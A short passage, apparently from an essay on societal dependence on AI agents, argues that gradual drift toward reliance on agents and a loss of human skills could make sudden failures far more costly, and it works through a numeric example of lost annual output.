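A defender of the bounding argument could reasonably restrict it to sudden failures, but it would then not cover slow ones. Drift could also still make sudden failures worse. Suppose that today a fault would stop 10% of output for 10 days, a loss of 0.27% of a year's output. If dependence on agents grew until the same fault stopped half of output, and a shortage of people able to do the work stretched repairs to 100 days, the loss would be 13.7%, or fifty times as much.
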